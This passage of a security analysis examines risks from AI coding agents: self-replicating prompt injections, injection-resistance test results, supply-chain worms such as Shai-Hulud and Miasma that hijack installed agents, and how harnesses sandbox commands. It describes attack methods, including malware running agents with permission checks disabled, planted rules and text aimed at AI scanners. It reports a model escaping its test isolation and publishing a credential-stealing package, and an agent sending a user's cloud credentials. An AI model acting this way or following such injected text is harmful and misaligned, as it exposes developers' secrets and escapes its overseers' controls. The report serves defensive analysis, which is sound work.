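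All the experiments ran on isolated private networks. OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined used controls that would have stopped it. The results do not transfer directly to coding agents. By default, an OpenClaw assistant in a group chat reads strangers' messages and acts on them without a second check, while an agent like Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment on one repository and has fewer ways to contact other agents.

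OpenAI has also found self-copying injections in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in September that GPT-Red, its internal attack-finding system, had discovered text that agents copied into their own emails and files. A Russian news report, *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026), says the text also spread through code comments, which would bring the problem into ordinary repositories. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models to resist such text. Outside commentators quoted by Cross advise companies to also limit which agents can write and what they can send out, which would still help if the training failed.

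### Spread outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of injected text copying itself from one coding agent to another outside a test. In August, the security commentator Miessler still described a large outbreak as a future possibility in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*.

Individual steps of this process have occurred in real incidents. The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's machine had misled a real agent, and in the Cline incident, text in a public issue appears to have led to a malicious release of a coding tool. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Snyk report on harmful OpenClaw add-ons that altered assistants' memory files to make the compromise last. The attackers spread those add-ons through a marketplace, so they did not need agents to pass them on.

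The Miasma worm of June 2026 spread through repositories and targeted coding agents. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports traces in more than 100 repositories belonging to dozens of accounts, including an official Microsoft repository that the attacker changed with a contributor's stolen token. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that the worm used settings files that run commands automatically. It is not a counterexample, because no model had to read and follow any instructions, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it. For the company, Miasma is evidence against the third premise, not the fourth.

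The injected text that Google found in Common Crawl was mostly crude. Google searched 2 to 3 billion pages per month for known injection phrases, had a model classify the matches, and reviewed the remainder by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Apart from jokes, the real examples were largely attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. The few that aimed to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found little use of the more advanced techniques published by researchers.

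The search could miss unfamiliar wording, and it could not show whether any agent obeyed the text. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents too.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The case for the fourth premise rests mostly on newer models' ability to resist injected text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026. The evaluation ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as disclosing sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

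| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Auto mode and Auto-review both use a reviewer model, while Full Access does not. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was much lower with the reviewer. The Claude models averaged only 0.09% even without auto mode, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. Their zero rate with auto mode is therefore little evidence of how much it adds.

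Some features of the test limit the comparison between the two companies:

- Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This might make them more effective against other Claude models, but Anthropic could also have corrected that model's weaknesses in its successors.
- Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. The companies' own browser safeguards were not part of the test, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks.
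- GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one.
- OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

#### What a zero shows

The result shows that three models resisted a varied set of attacks they had not seen before. That is progress since June 2025, when Willison thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a malicious web page.

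Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to have similar outcomes. If they are so similar that each scenario counts only once, *n* is 72 and the limit rises to about 4%. Similarly, the zero in ten trials in *Bad Memory* is compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

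These limits depend on future attacks resembling the ones tested, and attackers have good reason to try different ones. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes an automated system that starts from 136 real projects and repeatedly revises how it disguises harmful material in a repository. Gadgil and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one. Noma's researchers likewise varied their wording until GitHub's guardrails failed.

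Apollo Research's tests of auto mode's reviewer model, also done for Anthropic, show how much the choice of attacks matters. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones the reviewer would miss. The reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use. The zero result likewise doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

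Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security, and elsewhere calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". That judgement is fair if an attacker is targeting the company and can submit as many complaints as they like, but it goes too far for the crude attacks that Google found, since a 99% filter would stop nearly all of them. Gavish (2026) similarly says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

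Even a very resistant model therefore gives the company no reason to lower its estimate of the blast radius.

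## Supply-chain attacks that involved coding agents

The third premise also covers the packages a project installs. The documentation site's dependency list is a file inside the boundary, and one new line in it can bring a stranger's code onto a developer's laptop or into the CI pipeline. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches victims through third-party software or tools that the victims install.

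Coding agents have had three roles in recent attacks:

- *A tool for malware.* Malware on the machine starts the agent, uses its access to other services, or hides in its settings.
- *The tampered product.* The attacker changes the agent itself, and people install it.
- *The installer.* The agent recommends or installs the malicious package.

Keeping agents on low-stakes code mainly affects their role as installers, because it limits which projects they fetch packages for. It does not stop a developer from installing a tampered agent, or malware from starting an agent already on the developer's laptop.

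### Malware that started installed agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million weekly installs. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, describes how the boundary between outside contributors and the project's CI pipeline failed. A workflow that checked pull request titles ran with the repository's own permissions, even when a stranger had opened the pull request. An old default setting also gave the workflow write access to the whole repository. The attackers used that access to steal the token for publishing Nx's packages on npm.

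Anyone who got into the repository could publish to npm, which Strumpflohner calls the team's one critical mistake. This made even the check on pull request titles high-stakes code, though no other program depends on it.

The maintainers had some warning. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a researcher wrote publicly about the workflow on 21 August, the day it appeared. The team tried to remove the workflow the next day, but the old version remained accessible, and the attacker took the token on 24 August. A user reported the malicious releases about two hours after they began, and npm removed the packages about two hours later.

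#### What the attackers took

The malicious packages collected tokens and other secrets and posted them in public GitHub repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. One organization had more than 700 repositories exposed.

The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with its permission checks switched off and asked it to list files that might hold secrets. This worked less well than the attackers presumably hoped:

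- About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed, and some of those agents did not work because of missing credit or faulty settings.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
- Gemini's default limits on which folders it may read stopped almost a quarter of its attempts.
- In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

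The agents helped the malware take data in under a quarter of cases. In Wiz's sample, the 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. Most of the damage would therefore have occurred on machines with no agent. This result reflects the agents of mid-2025, and newer ones might search more thoroughly or refuse more often.

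#### The repair

The Nx team replaced its stored npm token with credentials that the pipeline requests for each release. The team now requires a person to approve every release, and requires approval before the pipeline runs on any outside contribution.

Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. The vast majority of the organizations that Wiz contacted directly had not known that the attack affected them.

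### Worms that spread through stolen tokens

A package worm repeats the Nx attack automatically. When someone installs an infected package, the worm collects the publishing credentials on that machine and infects every package those credentials cover (Trent, 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*).

The worm's path therefore depends on who holds which token. A dependency graph would show who might install an infected package, but not which other packages the worm could infect from that person's laptop. Miller's topology-based bound is a better guide because it assumes each compromised program uses every permission it has.

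| Worm | Date | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Hundreds of npm packages |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | November 2025 | 796 npm packages |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | April and May 2026 | More than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI in the wave of 11 May |
| Miasma | June 2026 | 89 or more npm packages, and at least 123 GitHub repositories |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | More than 400 or more than 1,300 npm packages, depending on the source |
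| testmetest | October 2026 | 42 GitHub repositories |

The two 2025 worms entered through infected packages and maintainers' stolen credentials, and did not require coding agents. An agent that installed one of the packages would have started the worm, just as a person installing it would have.

Estimates of their size changed from day to day. NCSC NZ's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) put the second worm at almost 500 packages on 25 November 2025. The final figure in the table comes from Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025), which adds that the infected packages had over 20 million weekly downloads. The download count measures how popular the packages were, not how many people installed an infected version.

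mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub* reports that the attackers uploaded the first malicious versions between 21 and 23 November and that public reports began on 24 November, so detection took one to three days. By then the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm had put stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. If it found no secrets, it could turn destructive. mnemonic advised victims to replace every affected credential, because removing the package does not disable stolen tokens.

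#### Worms begin to use agents

Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April 2026, when an attacker published malicious versions of four SAP packages that many business applications use. According to *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP*, the malware used a coding assistant's own GitHub access to commit malicious code to a corporate repository. The boundary between the infected machine and the repository failed because the assistant had access to both. This access made the assistant more important to the attack than the agents had been in Nx, where they added little.

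In a later wave on 11 May, the group TeamPCP published more than 400 malicious package versions within five hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*. The worm's source code became public the next day, which makes subsequent attacks harder to attribute. Zscaler ThreatLabz (2026) found that the campaign had also begun to include text meant to mislead AI security scanners. A company that uses a language model to check packages should therefore not rely on the model's approval alone.

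#### Miasma

Miasma, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, was discovered at Red Hat on 1 June 2026. An attacker used an employee's GitHub account to change a Red Hat project's pipeline, which then published infected versions of 32 packages. Together, the packages are downloaded about 80,000 times a week, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. Tenable, a security company, traces the attack to a stolen credential that had been in criminals' records for seven weeks.

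The boundary between one employee's account and the official release process failed. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, notes that the attacker bypassed code review entirely. Damage to Red Hat's own product seems to have been limited. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) explains that the packages supply parts of a web console, and that the company released no version of the console while the infected packages were available.

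Two days later, the worm infected another 57 npm packages and began to spread directly through GitHub repositories. It used the settings files described earlier, which run commands when somebody opens a project. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how the worm changed five repositories belonging to one maintainer in 49 seconds. These projects' npm packages were clean, so a package scanner would have found nothing wrong.

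Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the editor VS Code could each start the worm automatically. In Cursor, the worm relied on the agent following a planted rule, so that route was a case of prompt injection. A developer could also start the worm by running the project's tests. The count of 123 repositories is a minimum, because GitHub's search does not cover every branch.

On 2 June, Microsoft published an analysis of the Red Hat attack, and a few days later it was attacked itself. GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's organizations, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. One of the affected projects, durabletask, had already been attacked in May. The researcher Paul McCarty, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), thinks the attackers may never have fully lost the credentials they stole then. Expert Insights'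 *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that Microsoft restored the repositories after a review.

On 9 June, somebody published what they said was Miasma's full source code. According to the security company Dataminr, it targets 15 coding agents.

#### Larger and later cases

ChainDrop is probably the largest of these worms by the popularity of the packages it infected. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives figures equivalent to more than 400 million installs a week, over twenty times the total for Shai-Hulud 2.0. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that the attackers got in through GitHub accounts connected to Keyv, Cacheable and other popular libraries. The two articles appeared on the same day with very different package counts, perhaps because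 their sources counted differently.

Later attacks were smaller, but they show that the methods remain in use:

- In September, attackers put a program that steals developers' credentials into MemTensor's packages on both npm and PyPI, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).
- In October, the testmetest worm took over 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners. Like Miasma, it could start through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, according to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026).
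- In November, two malicious releases of an agent framework appeared on PyPI within 33 minutes. The malware ran every time Python started, as described in Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

### Coding tools that attackers tampered with

Developers usually give a coding agent broad access to their machines, which makes the agent itself a valuable target.

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had wider permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the next release included that code automatically. Two boundaries failed: the token gave the build system write access to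 the source code, and no check between the repository and the release caught the change.

According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the extension had nearly one million installs, and the planted code, which included a prompt, was meant to wipe data. The attacker committed the code on 13 July, and AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. AWS found that a syntax error by the attacker had kept the code from running, so customers lost nothing. It revoked the token, withdrew the release and published a clean one.

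#### The Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorized version of the command-line tool for Cline, a coding agent. This version installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant mentioned earlier, on users' machines without their consent. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else. The version was available for about eight hours. Cline's developers then released a corrected version, revoked the token and changed how they publish.

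The advisory does not explain how the attacker got the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points to Adnan Khan's finding that Cline's AI workflow for sorting public issues was vulnerable to prompt injection. If the attacker used this vulnerability, the boundary between public issues and the publishing token failed.

A company might have an agent sort issues because a wrong label does almost no harm. Cline's case suggests that the company should also check which credentials the workflow could obtain, including those held by other workflows in the same repository.

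### Packages that agents choose

Attackers can also influence which package an agent recommends. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarizes a break-in at a software company that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker had taken over an active session with a coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a malicious PyPI package. The malware then stole GitHub tokens and source code. A Shai-Hulud worm went on to infect about 100 of the company's internal repositories and one of its own packages.

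The boundary between the attacker and the developer's trusted assistant failed first, and the stolen tokens then gave access to the other repositories. The recommendation may have seemed more credible because it came from the assistant, although the summary has no details on how carefully anyone checked it.

Besides packages, agents can install skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of tasks. Skills run with the agent's permissions. Trent cites two surveys of public skills. Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined, while a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Snyk's figure includes problems that can result from carelessness, such as exposed secrets, so the lower figure is closer to the share of skills designed to do harm.

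#### Packages that do not exist

A model may also recommend a package that nobody has published. Normally, the installation fails. But an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and wait for agents to install it, an attack known as slopsquatting. Trent reports that researchers have documented large numbers of invented names, but gives no rate for current models.

Even a current rate would not show how often the company's agents install such packages, because an agent can look up a name before using it or correct itself after a failed installation. The company would also need to know how often the same invented name recurs, since an attacker gains little from registering a name that a model suggests only once. A useful test would be to run current agents on complete tasks and count the installations of unfamiliar packages.

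An agent can also publish a missing package itself, as in a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, the isolation around Claude Mythos 5 failed and the model reached the real internet. It found set-up instructions that named a Python package that did not exist. According to Trent's summary, the model created the package with code to steal credentials and published it on PyPI, believing it was still in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's own defences removed it, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner.

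No outside attacker took part, and the boundary between the exercise and the public registry failed. The instructions belonged to a fictional company and looked as harmless as any dependency list.

### Package-level countermeasures

The published countermeasures work at different points. Three of them protect whoever installs a package:

- A *lockfile* records the exact version of every dependency, usually with a checksum of its contents. The package manager then installs those versions until somebody updates the file.
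- *Disabling install scripts* stops a package from running its own code during installation.
- A *waiting period* makes the package manager ignore any release younger than a set age, such as a week.

The other two concern publishing. With *short-lived publishing credentials*, the registry gives a project's pipeline a credential for each release, so attackers have no permanent token to steal. A *provenance record* is a signed statement of which repository and pipeline built a package.

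| Countermeasure | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Nx and the package worms, in projects that kept to versions recorded before the attack | The Amazon Q extension, or Miasma's changes to repositories |
| Disabled install scripts | The malicious code in Nx, Cline and Red Hat's packages | The agent framework on PyPI, or Miasma's changes to repositories |
| Waiting period of one week | Installation of the malicious Nx, Cline and Shai-Hulud 2.0 releases | The Amazon Q extension, or Miasma's changes to repositories |
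| Short-lived publishing credentials | Use of a stolen permanent token, as in Cline | Mini Shai-Hulud's May wave, or Miasma at Red Hat |
| Required provenance records | Installation of the malicious Nx releases | Mini Shai-Hulud's May wave, or Miasma at Red Hat |

#### Protecting the installer

Lockfiles work well for routine builds but less well for agents, which often add or update dependencies. An agent that updates the lockfile during an attack records the malicious version, and every later build installs it. Some tools also run the latest version of a package regardless of the project's lockfile. The Nx team has since added checks for the places where its software does this.

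Disabling install scripts would have prevented much of the damage described here. But some legitimate packages need them to work, and an agent whose installation fails may try to turn them back on. Attackers have also adapted. In June 2026, Miasma's packages hid the worm's startup code where scanners that checked only the usual install scripts would miss it, and the malware in the agent framework did not run until Python started.

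The waiting period seems the most useful of the three, because the registry or the maintainers often remove malicious versions quickly. One day would have been enough for Nx and Cline, but not for the earliest Shai-Hulud 2.0 packages, which were up to three days old when the first public reports appeared. A week would have covered all three attacks. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody has to be able to approve exceptions.

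A waiting period also depends on someone else finding the problem in time. It offers little protection against a name that an attacker registered months before an agent invented it. For that, the company would need a list of approved packages. Trent recommends sending all package installations through an internal proxy or checking them against such a list. A proxy also helps because the agent can edit the settings in its own repository but not rules that administrators control.

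#### Protecting the publisher

Short-lived credentials do not help if the attacker controls the pipeline that receives them. The attacker in the Nx case could change what the release workflow ran, so replacing the permanent token alone would not have been enough. The new rule that a person must approve each release removes much of that risk.

Provenance records have a similar limit, because they can prove where a package came from but not that its code is safe. The absence of these records from the malicious Nx versions alerted the maintainers to the attack, but npm still let people install them. A rule against installing releases without a record would have blocked those versions, but not Red Hat's infected packages. Microsoft (2026) found that these packages carried authentic records because Red Hat's real pipeline had published them. SC Media likewise reports that the packages from Mini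 Shai-Hulud's May wave passed the standard integrity checks.

The system that issues the credentials can also have flaws. One in npm's version, Trusted Publishing, left more than 1,500 packages open to attack (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Permanent tokens are still not the better choice, since the thefts at Nx and Cline both involved them. A project can reduce the remaining risk by requiring a person's approval.

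#### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, the security company Air Security disclosed a vulnerability called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins from marketplaces that pin each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation.

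Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a plugin that a developer had installed months earlier. The researchers built working demonstrations, but Plugin4Shell was a disclosed vulnerability, not an attack on real users.

Air Security reported the flaw to the vendors in June. By the time of publication, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix is small. The agent compares the installed code with the pinned version and stops if they differ. Without this check, a company that had carefully reviewed every plugin would still have been exposed, because the installed code could differ from the code it had reviewed.

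### Incidents by boundary crossed

| Incident | Boundary crossed | Difference the agent made | Would keeping agents on low-stakes code have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | From a build token to an official release | The agent was the product | No |
| Nx, August 2025 | From outside contributors to the publishing token | Small, since the malware stole most secrets directly | No |
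| Shai-Hulud worms, 2025 | From one maintainer's tokens to all the packages they covered | None needed | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | Reportedly from a public issue to the publishing token | Probably decisive | No, since the agent's job already looked low-stakes |
| SAP packages, April 2026 | From an infected machine to a corporate repository | Large, because the malware used the assistant's access | Yes, if the assistant had access only to low-stakes repositories |
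| Miasma at Red Hat, June 2026 | From an employee's account to the official pipeline | None needed | No |
| Miasma in repositories, June 2026 | From a project's settings to the machines that opened it | Some, though an editor or a test run could also start the worm | Very little |
| Anthropic's exercise, disclosed July 2026 | From a test environment to a public registry | Decisive | No |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | From maintainers' accounts to popular packages | None needed | No |
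| Mandiant's case, September 2026 | From an assistant's session to about 100 internal repositories | Large, because the assistant recommended the package | Yes, if the session had held tokens only for low-stakes repositories |

In both cases where confinement would have helped, it would have worked by limiting credentials. Letting agents edit only low-stakes code would have made no difference if the assistant or the developer's laptop still had tokens for everything else.

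This is a serious problem for the third premise. Suppose an agent adds a malicious package to the documentation site on the laptop of a developer who also maintains the payment service. The agent has edited only the documentation, but the package can steal the payment service's token as soon as it runs. If the same agent works in a temporary environment that holds only the documentation site's token, the package can steal that token and little else. The risk of installing a package therefore depends on the machine where it runs, which the company does not account for when it sorts its projects by stakes.

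## Sandboxes and what they leave open

A malicious package can steal only what it can read and send from the machine where it runs. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict both reading and sending, so the limits apply even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. It is the first control the company relies on under the fifth premise, which assumes that technical and human controls keep the agent within its permissions.

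### How a sandboxed command runs

Suppose the documentation agent runs the site's tests on a developer's laptop. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains what happens in Claude Code once the user has switched on its built-in sandbox:

1. The harness checks its permission rules, which may forbid the command or require approval.
2. The harness starts the command inside the sandbox, and the operating system enforces the limits from then on.
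3. The command gets a restricted view of the files. By default, it can read almost everything on the laptop but can write only to the project folder.
4. The tests start other programs, such as a package manager. These child processes inherit the same limits, so launching another program does not remove them.
5. If one of these programs makes a network request, the request goes to a proxy, a program that passes traffic on to the internet. The proxy compares the requested host name with a list of approved ones. If the name is new, the harness asks the user, or refuses if an administrator has fixed the list.
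6. If the sandbox blocks something, the agent sees the error and can try another approach. It can also ask to run the command outside the sandbox, which needs the user's permission. Administrators can remove this option.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the command cannot change the proxy's rules. Anthropic introduced this sandbox in autumn 2025, along with a web version of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025).

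Codex works similarly, but its sandbox is on by default, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. In the standard mode, commands can edit the project folder but have no network access until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A stricter mode limits Codex to inspecting files unless the user approves more, and a full-access mode removes the sandbox.

The sandbox limits what a command can do, so the harness can run many commands without asking the user first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This figure measures convenience and does not show how much damage the sandbox prevented.

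### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic says that effective sandboxing requires limits on both network and file access, because an agent without a network limit could read a developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. If only its network access were limited, the agent could change system files in a way that restores that access.

Claude Code's default file limit lets the documentation agent read files all over the laptop, and one of them may contain a token for the payment service. This makes the network limit especially important. The developer can block the agent from reading particular folders, but first has to know which ones hold secrets.

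An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed how much can depend on these limits. A researcher on an internal security team emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, among ordinary set-up steps, to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions.

The instruction came from the user, so the model had no obvious reason to distrust it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the disclosure. A file access rule could have prevented the agent from reading the credentials, and a network access rule could have blocked the outgoing request.

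### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The host is the computer on which an isolated environment runs. Its kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, hardware and the network. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the host they share:

| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | Separate from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, the installed programs and usually most files, at least for reading | Write access and network access |
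| Container | The kernel, and any folders that someone connects to the container | The file system, the list of running programs and usually the network |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, and any connected folders | The kernel, the file system and the list of running programs |

Coding agents use three main mechanisms for operating-system sandboxes:

- *Seatbelt* is part of macOS. It checks a program's actions against a set of rules.
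- *Bubblewrap* runs on Linux. It gives a program its own view of the system, which contains only the folders, network connections and other programs that the harness has included.
- *Landlock* is a feature of the Linux kernel. It lets a program give up access it does not need, and the program's children cannot regain that access. Codex keeps Landlock only as a fallback for Bubblewrap.

A sandbox can behave differently on each operating system. When someone runs Claude Code inside Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, macOS checks protected files each time a program tries to write to them. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files when it starts and can miss any that the session creates later. Anthropic advises users to review what the session created.

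Sandboxes and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it could undermine them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic considers it the strongest form of separation. But it takes longer to start, and security software on the host cannot see what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges this is not live monitoring. This limited visibility matters because logs help investigators. For example, when security software flags unusual behaviour by Codex, OpenAI uses the agent's logs, including its blocked network requests, to work out what happened.

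Practical problems can also lead a vendor to move parts of an agent out of isolation. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to work with other programs there. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, but a company that chose the product for its virtual machine would have to check which parts still run inside it.

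### Sandboxes in eleven harnesses

Barbaste and colleagues chose their eleven harnesses to cover a range of design philosophies, maturity and market positions. They included one product each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and seven open-source projects. They read about four million lines of code and compared the harnesses on seven dimensions, including safety and permissions. Most of the code came from releases available in July 2026. For Claude Code, they used a copy of the source that had circulated since March, so those findings may be out of date.

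| Sandbox | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Built in | Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands |
| Optional | Claude Code, Hermes, Mini-SWE-Agent |
| None | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. OpenHands runs its work in containers or on remote machines. Hermes can do the same, but it has no isolation when it runs commands directly on the user's computer.

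Two of the entries under "None" need qualification. Mistral's hosted product, Vibe Code Web, runs in a sandbox, according to Mistral's *Security*. In the AgentWorm experiments, a sandbox in OpenClaw stopped the worm, so the study may have counted only what OpenClaw does by default.

The word "sandbox" can be misleading. In OpenCode's source, it refers to a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository. A worktree keeps sets of edits separate, but it does not restrict what a command can read, change or send.

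A company cannot assume that a large, popular product isolates its commands. Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines of code but no operating-system sandbox of their own. More of the effort in Hermes goes into scanning for harmful text, and in OpenCode into analysing commands for its permission rules. The July edition of the study cites both in rejecting an earlier edition's suggestion that the largest harnesses were the ones with sandboxes.

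The study describes what the code contains. It did not test whether the sandboxes work, and it cannot show how many people use the optional ones. The security firm NCC Group notes that some coding agents leave sandboxing off by default and that protection varies between operating systems.

Switching on a sandbox does not guarantee that commands will run inside it. If Claude Code's built-in sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, the harness shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to run commands in that case. The company should use that setting if it counts the sandbox as part of the boundary.

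#### Pi's case against a built-in sandbox

Pi is a deliberately minimal harness, and its developers chose not to include a sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues quote the developers' argument that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

Pi's documentation tells users to treat commands and code from the model as untrusted. It says that watching the agent, trusting a project folder and reviewing changes do not create a security boundary. It advises users who want one to run all of Pi in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, with only the files and credentials it needs. It also describes how to run only Pi's built-in tools in isolation while Pi itself stays on the host.

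The argument is somewhat persuasive. A developer who sees that a sandbox is on may reasonably assume that it covers everything the agent does, and Claude Code's does not. But the alternative depends on every user setting up isolation. For a company with many developers, a partial sandbox that is on by default, with its gaps clearly explained, seems safer than none. The company could also follow Pi's advice and provide a container that everyone must use.

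### Limits that vendors document

#### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. The file tools follow the harness's permission rules, but an MCP server may be able to contact a destination that the sandbox would block.

Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended work. To cover the tools it leaves out, a user has to run the entire Claude Code process inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Administrators can enforce the built-in sandbox through Claude Code's settings, but they need separate tools, such as device management software, to enforce the other three options.

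Zed's *Sandboxing* describes similar limits in Zed, a code editor with its own agent. The sandbox covers the agent's terminal commands and the tool that fetches web pages. It does not cover the editor, its extensions or any other agents that run in it.

Some tools do not run on the company's machines. According to OpenAI's documentation, remote MCP servers in one of its services for building agents connect from OpenAI's systems. The company's network rules for the agent's environment would not apply to those connections.

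No form of isolation changes what the harness sends to the model provider, either.

#### Files that other programs run later

A sandbox normally leaves the project folder writable because the agent needs to edit files there. The agent can therefore still delete the company's documentation pages or introduce errors into them.

A changed file can also have effects outside the sandbox. Zed warns that an editor, a build tool or Git may later run something the agent wrote, this time without the sandbox's limits. Protected paths cover only some of these files.

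Docker's *Workspace trust* gives the same warning for Docker's sandboxes, where changes to the project appear on the host immediately by default. It advises users to review the changed files before trusting them, as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

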